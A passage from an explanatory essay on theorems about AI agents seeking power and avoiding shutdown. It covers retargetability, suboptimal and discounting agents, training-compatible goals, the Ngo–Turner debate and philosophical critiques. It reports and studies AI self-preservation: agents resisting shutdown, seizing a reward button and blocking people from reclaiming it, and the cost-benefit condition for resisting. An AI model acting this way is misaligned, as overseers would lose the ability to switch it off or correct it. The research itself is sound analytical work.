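The 2 appears because the agent may underrate the best action's next state by ε and overrate another's by ε, so it can prefer an action worse by up to 2ε. The γ appears because the misjudged states are one step away, so the errors are discounted once. The agent may repeat the mistake at every step, and dividing by 1−γ sums the discounted losses.

The maximum loss is eleven times larger at γ = 0.99 (198ε) than at γ = 0.9 (18ε), mostly because total values are also larger for a more patient agent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Measured per step, the loss is at most about 2ε in both cases.

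The patient agent does need more accurate estimates relative to the size of the values. Suppose its estimates are off by up to 1% of the highest possible value, so ε is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99. The bound on the loss is then 1.8 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is 198, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible value is 100. The bound is informative at γ = 0.99 only when the error is below about 0.5% of the highest value.

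The bound describes the worst case, and *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a chapter of online notes, says it is quite likely loose. But an example can come close to it. An agent with a γ of 0.9 receives −1.7 for each step it stays in its current state. It can instead move, for a reward of 0, to a second state where it stays forever and receives nothing. Both states have a true value of 0, since the agent can always leave the first. If it values the first state at 1 and the second at −1, it estimates the value of staying as −1.7 + 0.9 = −0.8 and of leaving as −0.9. It therefore stays forever and loses 17, close to the bound of 18.

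A small loss also doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves like an optimal one. Singh and Yee point out that if the task is only to reach a goal, a low discount factor can make success and complete failure differ very little in value. With γ = 0.9, a single reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth less than 0.00003 now, so an agent that never sets out for it is nearly optimal by this measure.

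We can apply the bound's assumption to shutdown in the small world. Suppose the agent's estimates of the value of shutdown and of carrying on are each wrong by at most δ, measured per step. In the worst case, it overrates shutdown by δ and underrates carrying on by δ, which lowers its chance of carrying on by at most 2δ. The optimal agent's chance of carrying on is 1/2 + γᵏ/4, so errors smaller than γᵏ/8 can't remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. With 20 waiting states, this allows errors of up to about 0.10 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.015 at γ = 0.9, because a less patient agent has a weaker tendency to begin with.

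Nobody knows ε in practice, because calculating it requires the optimal values that the agent is trying to estimate. Singh and Yee describe an upper bound that doesn't require those values. If looking one more step ahead changes none of the agent's estimates by more than some amount, then ε is at most that amount divided by 1−γ. But at γ = 0.99, a change of only 0.01 still allows an ε of 1, which, as we have just seen, guarantees nothing.

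Turner's thesis has related results about POWER for agents with ε-optimal policies, which lose at most ε per step from any state. If an agent has such a policy for every reward function, its POWER is within ε of the optimal agent's. If one action leads to strictly more POWER than another for the optimal agent, it also does for any agent with a small enough ε. In the world with hidden end states, going right leads to 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12 more POWER, so ε has to be below 1/12.

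The agent that can't find the hidden end states is far outside this range. If the only rewarded state is a hidden one, the agent gets 0 after going right when it could have had 1, so its ε is 1. Turner proves that when ε is as large as the whole range of rewards, every policy counts as ε-optimal. He says these results don't seem very practically interesting, since ε may have to be extremely small. He refers readers to his work with Prasad Tadepalli, where they replace near-optimality with a broader condition called retargetability.

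### Why an inaccurate model favours a shorter horizon

So far, the agent has planned with the same discount factor that defines its goal. But engineers sometimes plan with a lower one when the agent's model of the world is poor. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains that this reduces overfitting, in which a planner mistakes chance patterns in its data for real features of the world.

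Their argument counts the policies that a planner might choose. Fix the rewards, and ask which policies would be optimal under some possible set of transitions between states:

1. At a planning γ of 0, the only such policy is to take the highest immediate reward in each state, unless there are ties. The planner ignores what happens next, so errors about transitions can't mislead it.
2. Raising γ never removes a policy from the list. If a policy is optimal in some world at a low γ, it is also optimal at a higher γ in a slowed-down copy of that world, where the agent sometimes stays put for a step.
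3. At a high enough γ, the list contains a large share of all policies. With ten states and two actions, it has at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

A planner with little data and many candidate policies is more likely to pick one that looks good only by accident. Jiang and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a sum of two terms. The first grows as the planning γ falls below the true γ, because the planner neglects later rewards. The second grows as the planning γ rises, because there are more candidate policies and errors build up over more steps. More data shrinks this second term, so the best planning γ is usually an intermediate value that rises as data accumulates.

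The bound is too loose to help choose γ. If the true γ is 0.99, planning with 0.98 makes the first term half of the highest possible value. The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, gave planners between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour in each, and scored the resulting policies at γ = 0.99. On average, the best planning γ lay between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. It also rose in almost every individual world.

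Better knowledge from other sources has the same effect. *POMRL* reports that, with the same number of samples, a planner with a more accurate prior belief about the transitions loses less value and does best with a longer horizon.

Planning depth follows the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues tested a Monte Carlo tree search planner, which simulates many possible futures from the current state and favours the actions that turn out best. It had an accurate simulator but could run only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision. An intermediate depth always gave the most reward, and the best depth rose with the number of simulations. Searching past that depth without more simulations lowered the reward, because the planner spread the same number of simulations over many more possible futures.

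If the model is accurate and the agent has ample computation, this reason for a short horizon disappears. Jiang, Singh and Tewari study that case in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* and identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit how much a shallow planner loses.

An agent with a patient goal can therefore still plan short-sightedly, which makes it less likely to avoid shutdown. In the small world with five waiting states, an agent whose goal has a γ of 0.99 carries on 74% of the time if it also plans with 0.99. If its model is poor and it plans with 0.6, it carries on only 52% of the time, although its goal is the same. Giving it more data would raise its best planning γ, so it would avoid shutdown more often without any change in its goal.

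Learning algorithms can impose a similar limit. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) trained agents on a task of finite length and found that TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, failed when γ was above 0.99. The paper proposes learning a substitute reward that lets an agent with a lower γ earn more total reward under the original reward function. Even at 0.99, the highest γ that worked, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400.

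### A patient agent with an imperfect search

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which discounting and search errors both affect the result. The agent knew its environment perfectly. At each step it could take an immediate reward of 4 or continue along a path that gave no reward until the sixth step, which gave 1,000. It chose by Monte Carlo tree search, with 10,000 simulations and a planning depth of ten steps.

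Lamont and colleagues tried discount factors from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The agent always took the small reward at 0.4 and below, switched erratically between taking it and waiting at 0.5, and always waited at 0.6 and above. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward gave a total of 792, and always waiting gave 33,000.

Lamont and colleagues explain the erratic behaviour by saying that the two policies probably have similar discounted values at γ = 0.5, so small search errors can change which one the agent chooses. But with their rewards, the values are far apart. The delayed reward is worth 1,000 × 0.5⁵, or about 31, while taking 4 at every step forever is worth 8, so a perfect planner would wait. Waiting is also slightly better at γ = 0.4, at about 10 against 7, although one more step of delay would reverse that. The search therefore probably made larger errors than Lamont and colleagues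 suggest, and the change in behaviour near 0.5 doesn't show exactly where waiting becomes the better choice.

One likely reason is that the delayed reward is hard to find. A simulation finds it only by choosing to wait six times in a row, which has a 1 in 64 chance of happening if it picks between the two actions at random. The small reward appears on the first step. A search that concentrates early on actions that have already produced reward can neglect the better path, and a lower γ reduces the value the search gives that path when it does find it.

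Search depth also matters. Lamont and colleagues note that the agent must search at least seven steps ahead to find the delayed reward. With a depth of six, an agent that didn't discount at all would take the small reward every time and finish with 792, just like an agent with a γ of 0.1. Its score would not show whether it was impatient or hadn't searched far enough. A deeper search would distinguish the two agents, because only the patient one would start to wait.

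## Do the power-seeking results survive without optimality?

Agents that pick outcomes at random, settle for an acceptable one or seek out the worst tend to avoid shutdown, as optimal agents do, as long as they choose between outcomes and have no built-in bias towards shutdown. The more general theorems still require the agent to be patient, because an agent that discounts has to compare outcomes that arrive at different times.

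### What retargetability means

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a property called retargetability. It describes an agent by its decision procedure, which takes a parameter, such as a utility function over outcomes, and gives the probability that the agent brings about each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if, whenever a parameter makes the agent more likely to end up in A than in B, applying a certain fixed permutation to that parameter makes B more likely than A.

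Their main example reduces the earlier Pac-Man choice to three final outcomes: death if he goes left, and a cherry or an apple if he goes right. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, an agent that always picks the outcome with the highest utility picks death. If we swap the utilities of death and the cherry, it picks the cherry. If we instead swap those of death and the apple, it picks the apple.

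There are six ways to assign the three numbers to the three outcomes, and death gets the 10 in two of them. For each of those two, either of two swaps produces an assignment that leads to survival, and the four resulting assignments are all different. Four of the six assignments therefore lead to survival and two lead to death.

Turner and Tadepalli prove a general form of this argument. Suppose there are n permutations, each of which turns any parameter that favours A into one that favours B. Suppose also that two different permutations never turn A-favouring parameters into the same result. Then at least n times as many versions of any parameter favour B as favour A. The proof only needs counting:

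1. Take all the versions that favour A, and call their number m.
2. Apply the first permutation to each of them. A permutation never turns two different parameters into the same one, so this gives m different versions that favour B.
3. Apply the second permutation to the original m versions. This gives another m versions that favour B, none of which appeared in the previous step.
4. After all n permutations, there are at least n × m versions that favour B.

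The condition about overlap is necessary. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial procedure in which three of the six versions favour death. Both swaps turn each of these into a version that favours survival, but they produce the same three versions, so only three versions favour survival, the same number as favour death.

The 2021 paper left open whether more symmetries guarantee a stronger incentive, and the theorem resolves this question. In the two-room world, an average-reward agent can settle in three states other than shutdown, so avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least three quarters of the versions of every reward function. The same count gives the three quarters we found in the small world.

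### Agents that don't maximise

The theorem is useful because many decision procedures meet its condition. The table shows Pac-Man's chance of surviving under four of them, for each of the six versions of the utility function.

| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann agent | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
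| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |

The minimiser picks the outcome with the lowest utility. This is the same as maximising the utility function with its signs reversed, so it also survives in four versions out of six. A Boltzmann agent favours better outcomes, choosing each with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility. The temperature T sets how random the choice is and is 1 in the table. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes that reach some threshold, here a utility of 3. It is more likely to survive than die in two versions, and equally likely to do either in the other four.

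Each column averages 2/3 because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to survive, and each outcome gets the same share of the choices over the six versions. The shares are equal because all four procedures choose based only on the outcomes' utilities.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that this holds for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Their examples include agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and quantilisers, which pick at random from some top fraction of the options. Some AI safety researchers have proposed satisficers and quantilisers as milder alternatives to maximisers. These alternatives may be safer in other ways, but a less demanding decision rule doesn't by itself remove the tendency to keep options open.

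The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent that takes a number from 1 to 6 as its parameter and dies only if the number is 1. Changing the 1 to any of the other five numbers makes the agent survive, so five of the six parameter values lead to survival.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always chooses death, because permuting its utility function doesn't change what it does. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes uniformly at random also ignores its utility function, but it survives two times out of three under every permutation. It is never more likely to die than survive, so the condition holds automatically. The theorem can therefore cover an agent that doesn't respond to its goal, provided the agent doesn't favour the smaller set of outcomes.

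Picking a random outcome is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to randomly turning the steering wheel. A Pac-Man agent that pressed random buttons would probably die early. Bringing about a randomly chosen outcome takes a lot of competence, which the theorem assumes the agent has.

The last example is a simple learning algorithm that has 100 trials to learn which of five actions, each with a fixed reward, is best. On most trials it takes the action that looks best so far, and with a small probability ε it tries one of the others. The chance that it finds the best action is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is about 92% if ε is 0.1. After training, it almost always does what an optimal agent would do, so changing the rewards changes what it learns. For any given action, at least four times as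 many reward assignments lead it to learn one of the other four actions as lead it to learn that one. With only a few trials, an algorithm that started out preferring one action might never try the others, and it would then behave like the stubborn agent.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply these ideas to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple, avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare.

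Turner and Tadepalli begin with the first move, where the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every move except down leads to death. If we retarget the agent by permuting the rewards attached to moves, most versions favour one of the other four moves, and the agent dies. If we instead permute the rewards attached to final outcomes, most versions favour staying alive, so the agent goes down. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargeting over actions less worrying than retargeting over outcomes, but also less useful in practice, since people usually want an AI system to achieve results rather than make particular movements.

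The next question is whether the agent leaves the first room when the reward depends only on what is on the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the room, because the score, the inventory and the room itself can all be different. If there are n times as many possible screens outside the room as inside it, at least n times as many versions of the reward function favour leaving as favour staying. This assumes a planner that can find a route to any possible screen, which would mean searching every sequence of 1,000 moves.

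A designer wouldn't write such a reward function, because it can assign an unrelated number to every possible screen. Turner and Tadepalli therefore also consider one that gives a fixed reward for each key, sword, torch or amulet the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing, while one who leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. If every item has a positive value, we can swap the key's value with that of any of the other three items, so at least three times as many versions of the reward function favour leaving as favour staying.

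A learning algorithm has to discover these options. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on this game in published tests, so Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. The player needs the key to leave the room, and every other item is outside. Since DQN never received a reward for any item, changing the items' values would not have changed its training experience or the behaviour it learned. Nobody could therefore have retargeted it to leave the room by changing those rewards.

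Now suppose an algorithm can explore the next three rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it still stays in the first room, it must value the key more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. This conclusion may be weaker than necessary, because the player can also finish with both items. An algorithm that found this option would leave the room whenever both items had positive value.

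Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that is much better at exploring, to be even more retargetable. They suggest that this holds in general, and that better algorithms are often more impressive because people can direct them towards more kinds of outcome. If so, progress in AI would make the theorem apply to more systems. They argued that the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 weren't dangerous because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown, although they had no fewer reasons to stay active than an optimal agent.

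Turner and Tadepalli's proofs cover the ideal planner and the five-action learner, but their claims about DQN and Go-Explore rest on published results and informal reasoning. They did not train any agents on permuted rewards to see how many left the room. That experiment is possible in principle, and it would test their claim that better exploration makes an algorithm more retargetable.

### What the theorem still assumes

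The theorem doesn't assume that agents choose optimally, but it keeps most of the rest of the 2021 framework. The larger set of outcomes must still contain copies of the smaller one, and each permutation must map the agent's full set of options onto itself. The main results also assume a finite number of options. Turner and Tadepalli say they don't yet see how to apply the theorem to partially observed environments with infinitely many states.

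Only options the agent can bring about count toward the theorem's guarantee. In the small world, an agent that knows how to reach all three end states has three swaps that lead it away from shutdown, while an agent that knows how to reach only one has one swap. For the second agent, the theorem guarantees no more than an even split between avoiding shutdown and accepting it, which matches the 1/2 we found in the previous section. Retargetability therefore allows for poor choices among known options, but it doesn't compensate for options the agent hasn't found.

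The conclusion is also still about a majority of permuted goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which discusses AI systems' incentives when humans can override them, describes these results as tendencies across the space of goals rather than facts about any particular agent. Thorstad expects many of his objections to the 2021 theorems to apply to the later ones for related reasons. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that results can give only limited support to instrumental convergence if they depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment, because instrumental convergence is supposed to hold across a wide range of both.

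### Does an agent still need to be farsighted?

In Turner and Tadepalli's leading examples, utility doesn't depend on how long an outcome takes or what happens on the way. Pac-Man's utility depends only on where he ends up, as it would under average reward, and utility in Montezuma's Revenge depends only on the screen at step 1,000. The Montezuma's Revenge example resembles the undiscounted episodes that developers use to train many language-model agents.

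The theorem can also handle discounting. We can treat each plan's visit distribution, rather than its final state, as the outcome, so that a plan's utility is its discounted reward. But the condition about copies then becomes the step-for-step match that Proposition 6.9 requires, and the small world doesn't meet that requirement.

The "one bad state" reward function shows what can happen when there is no match. Suppose a Boltzmann agent with a γ of 0.9 is in the small world with ten waiting states. It can shut down or carry on to one of the three end states, and it scores each of these four plans by its weighted average reward per step. At a temperature of 0.01, it is more likely to shut down in the ten versions of the reward function where a waiting state is bad, and more likely to carry on in the other five. Most versions therefore favour shutdown, even though three of the four plans involve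 carrying on.

At a temperature of 0.1, the same agent is more likely to carry on than to shut down in all 15 versions, because it chooses almost at random among four plans, three of which involve carrying on. Here, worse decisions produce a stronger tendency to avoid shutdown. As with the errors in the previous section, this depends on the agent choosing between outcomes rather than just between its two first moves.

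Greedy agents can be retargetable too, but only over their next move, so the theorem doesn't show that they favour keeping their options open. The theorem supports a conclusion about shutdown only if the agent gives enough weight to what happens after its next move.

### Goals that fit an agent's training

Turner and Tadepalli count every permutation of a goal, but training rules out many of them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. They count only the goals in the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

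In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit what the agent did. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, with a choice between shutting down and carrying on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so training didn't determine how much it values them. We can therefore permute the rewards of these states and still have a goal that fits the agent's behaviour in training. This step works best if the agent could not have reached the new states during training. Otherwise, a high enough reward in one of them could have made different training behaviour optimal, and the permuted goal would no longer fit.

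The next step is to find states that the agent can reach and then keep returning to. Suppose shutting down is optimal under some goal. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of these states makes avoiding shutdown optimal, because the agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly. If there are n such states, then at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals (three quarters when n = 3) lead the agent to avoid shutdown, ignoring ties.

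A state is suitable if the agent's visits to it, each discounted for delay, add up to more than one. If the agent first arrives on step ℓ and can then stay, the total is γ^(ℓ−1)/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. The total is above one for states up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99. A more patient agent therefore has more suitable states, and a larger share of its possible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

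These thresholds are surprisingly low, given that the small world can favour shutdown at any γ below 1. They are low because Krakovna and Kramar's agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas the agent in the small world receives it at every step forever. If their agent also received it forever, shutdown's discounted total would be 1/(1−γ), more than the total for any state that takes longer than one step to reach. The proof would then fail for those states at every γ below 1. A single reward makes sense if shutdown ends the episode and the agent cares only about reward within it, but less so if the agent cares about what happens after it is switched off.

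The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters. If shutdown gives a reward only once, an agent that gets a negative reward at every step it keeps running has a reason to shut down. Krakovna and Kramar exclude such goals and list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with a finite environment, a high discount factor and a large change from training. They also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, and they call for work on how likely all these assumptions are to hold.

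Krakovna and Kramar's proof still relies on optimality, although *The Veto Variable* describes their result as moving the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in the new situation, and it defines the compatible goals as those for which the agent acted optimally in training. If the agent made mistakes in training, the set would contain only goals for which those mistakes were optimal. Krakovna and Kramar make the range of goals more realistic, but their agent is less realistic than the ones Turner and Tadepalli allow.

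### What competence at long tasks implies

Another way to drop optimality is to start from what an agent can achieve, without assuming anything about how it makes decisions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can be given many different goals. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving every goal up to depth n is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance for that goal. This kind of limit is called a regret bound. The agent doesn't have to be optimal, maximise anything or have a discount factor.

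Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices contain a model of its environment. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. To find out whether the agent knows this, we ask it to press the button 100 times and give it two ways to succeed. If it begins with action A, the door must then open at most k times. If it begins with action B, the door must open more than k times. A competent agent picks A when k is high and B when k is low, switching when k is near 70, so we can estimate the probability from the switching point.

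If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the estimate we get from the agent is off by at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

For P = 0.5, the limit is about 0.07 for an agent that fails 10% of the time on goals of depth 101. The limit is also about 0.07 for an agent that fails 90% of the time on goals of depth 1,001. Even a very unreliable agent must therefore know its environment well if it can sometimes complete very long tasks. The theorem allows an agent to know less about rare events, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be large compared with a tiny probability. An agent could meet the standard without knowing about an outcome that almost never happens.

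The result doesn't hold for agents that optimise only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices can't give us any useful limits on the probabilities, even if it is optimal for every one-step goal. Roughly, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, and that action can be the same whether its chance of success is 90% or 20%. With longer goals, the agent has to compare combinations of events, so its best choice depends on the probabilities themselves.

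They also tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee was empty for all of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that choose at random, if the random agents fail less than 50% of the time. This version also requires competence at far fewer goals.

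These results are more about foresight than power-seeking. In the previous section, agents that didn't know where their actions led had a weaker tendency to avoid shutdown. An agent that is competent at many long tasks can't be as ignorant of where its actions lead. It is also easy to retarget, since people can change the outcome by giving it a different goal. But Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's choices contain a model of the world, and the agent may not use that model to plan. Their theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out a permanent shutdown state.

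## Is the optimal policy a useful simplification or a misleading one?

Optimal policies are useful for working out which actions a given goal favours, but they are a poor guide to what a trained system will do. The theorems do not establish which goals training produces, or whether a trained system optimises a goal at all. Turner defended optimal policies against this criticism in 2020 and later accepted it. The criticism would apply even if real agents were perfectly patient and accurate, so it is separate from the doubts about discounting and misjudgement.

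### The exchange between Ngo and Turner

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, told Turner in an online discussion that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He asked what the optimal policy for humans would be. If the aim is reproductive fitness, that policy is the best possible arrangement of neurons, and people who had it would probably be born knowing a vast amount. Knowing this doesn't help anyone predict or change what real people do.

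Turner disagreed, arguing that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, so anyone who expects a design to be dangerous under an optimal policy but safe in practice should be able to explain why. He also argued that optimal behaviour is easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour. He conceded in a footnote that the convergence proofs cover "tabular" algorithms, which store a separate entry for each state, and that nobody uses these for serious work.

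Ngo replied that almost none of the proofs carry over to the neural networks developers use, and that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computation. He also denied that we have to understand the optimum first. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the computer game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, was not going to take over the world. This example supports his point less than it seems to, because in an MDP that contains only the game, no state represents taking over the world, so an optimal policy couldn't do it either.

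Turner compared his method to the physicist's joke about a spherical cow. He argued that you learn more by starting with a sphere and asking which differences from a real cow matter than by refusing to think about spheres. Ngo answered that some simplifications describe a different thing, and that Turner had in effect given the cow infinite weight, so that a hill would fall into it. An optimal tabular policy lists the best action for every state, which Ngo said makes it a cheat sheet rather than a skill, and the two look alike only in very simple settings. He compared it to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up stored replies.

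Turner then defended a narrower claim. We can't predict what a superintelligent agent will do, but we can rule out any plan if even we can see a better one for the agent's purposes, just as we can rule out the chess champion Garry Kasparov letting an amateur checkmate him in two moves. Turner also warned against a bad version of this argument. Suppose the laws of physics gave godlike power to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions. Most optimal agents would perform it at once, but a real agent might never discover it. Avoiding shutdown is different, he argued, because for a randomly drawn reward function we can usually think of a plan that beats shutdown, so a superintelligent agent can too.

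Ngo's final objection was that the goals an agent gets from training may be very different from the reward function. Neural networks might be good at learning rules and bad at learning to plan towards outcomes. Agents could then earn high reward under almost any reward function without seeking power. Turner agreed that this was important but treated it as a separate concern, and he remained highly sceptical that studying the idealised case made anyone's reasoning worse.

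### What a suboptimal agent needs in order to resist shutdown

Turner's inference is a good answer to the point about infinite computation, because an agent only has to find a plan it prefers to shutdown, not the best plan. Turner later formalized this in his work on retargetability. But an agent's intelligence alone isn't enough to support the inference.

The agent must understand that shutdown is coming, know how to prevent it, and know of something better. Knowing of one alternative isn't enough to support the "usually" in Turner's argument. In the small world with uniform rewards, a very patient agent that knows of only one end state prefers it to shutdown half the time, while one that knows of nine prefers at least one of them 90% of the time. A capable agent in a rich environment could easily know of that many.

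Resisting must also be worth the trouble. Suppose it succeeds with probability p and costs the agent c, and a failed attempt ends in shutdown anyway. If shutdown is worth s and the best known alternative is worth e, the agent gains by resisting only when

p(e − s) > c

If e is 0.75, s is 0.5 and resisting has a one in five chance of success, the expected gain from resisting is 0.05. The agent complies if the downsides of resisting outweigh that gain, including anything it dislikes doing, such as deceiving people.

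The remaining condition concerns what the agent wants, and here the comparison with Kasparov fails. We can predict his play because he is good at chess and wants to win. He might allow the checkmate if he were playing a child he hoped to encourage. Likewise, we can infer from an AI system's ability that, for many goals, it could find a better plan than shutdown, but not that it has one of those goals. If it has learned to stop when its operators tell it to, it may never compare shutdown with other plans. Turner's inference therefore answers Ngo's objection about computation, but it assumes the kind of goal that Ngo questions in his last objection.

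### Why Turner changed his mind

Turner had begun to move away from maximisers by September 2021. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called objective maximisation an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties we want from advanced AI. He based this partly on the theorems, in effect using them as an argument against building agents that consider every outcome they could bring about and pick the one their rule ranks highest.

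He later commented on the 2020 exchange that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that not listening had been a serious error that made his own work much less useful. He gave the reason in his May 2023 note dismissing *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* as irrelevant to alignment in practice. Real policies aren't optimal, and reward functions aren't goals. Reward usually determines how training changes the network.

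The note refers readers to Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In one of its examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations behind the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later works out that it could press the button itself. Doing so would make it more likely to press the button again, but no earlier update has given it a reason to want that, so it can understand how to get more reward and still prefer to tidy up.

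Suppose the robot has perfect foresight and a discount factor very close to 1. If reward is defined as button presses, the optimal policy is to seize the button and keep anyone from taking it back. A robot whose goal is a tidy room won't follow that policy, however patient and accurate it is. It will follow the best policy for its own goal, and it will stop when people ask if that goal includes doing so.

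Turner argues that selecting for agents that get reward need not produce agents that want it, just as evolution selected people for reproductive fitness without making them want to maximise it. This is close to Ngo's opening example. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it, such as reaching the end of the level in CoinRun.

This argument has limits. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is a planner that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest. Turner accepts that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, would maximise reward. In 2023 he narrowed the essay's scope to methods that adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment.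 The narrower version still covers GRPO, which is widely used to train language models.

By 2025 Turner considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He still didn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a system that reliably puts reward above finishing its task.

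### What the theorems may still describe

Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about one kind of agent, which uses an internal utility function to choose between plans in terms of its own picture of the world. The mathematics is the same on this reading, but "most reward functions" becomes "most goals that a network might learn", and nobody knows how likely each of those goals is.

His own essay relies on instrumental convergence in this sense. He expects a clever robot to leave the button alone because pressing it could replace the robot's interest in tidiness with an interest in pressing buttons, and less tidying would get done. The same robot might want control of the button to stop other people from changing its goals. So a system that doesn't care about reward can still seek power to advance whatever it does care about.

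This reading still requires the network to contain something like a utility function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* objects to treating an intelligent agent as a "unitary optimizer" with one overriding goal. Evolution gave humans many separate drives and no single module for values, so people compromise between their drives and sometimes choose at random. The paper predicts that capable AI will need the same flexibility and notes that language models take most of their values from human writing.

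Having many values doesn't remove the tendency to avoid shutdown, though. A reward function can combine any number of concerns, and the Boltzmann agents discussed earlier avoid shutdown even though they choose partly at random. It matters more whether any of those values count against resisting people, and a system that learned its values from human writing may well have some that do.

### From useful to pursued

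Philosophical critics also distinguish between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), observes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take time that he values more and would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would face lower costs. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the agent's desires.

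This criticism applies to Turner and colleagues' results about POWER, which describe how good a position is to hold but leave out the drawbacks of getting there. It doesn't apply to their results about optimal actions, because the reward function already includes whatever the agent counts as a drawback.

Thorstad, who made a similar point with his example of robbing a bank, also argues that the degree of power-seeking matters. Most people pursue some money, few rob banks, and very few try to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power until humanity had permanently lost control. Turner and colleagues derive a tendency to avoid shutdown, but only conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense. Their POWER also needn't threaten anyone, since an agent could use it to save the whales. But the shutdown result would matter even if the conjecture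 were false, because an agent that won't let people switch it off has removed a safeguard they depend on.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's next argument concerns how the theorems count options. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. For most reward functions, entering it is then optimal at least as often as any alternative, at every discount factor.

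The effect is strong in the small world. With one shutdown state and three end states, an average-reward agent shuts down a quarter of the time. If we replace shutdown with 27 dream states, the agent can settle in 30 places and enters Dreamland 90% of the time.

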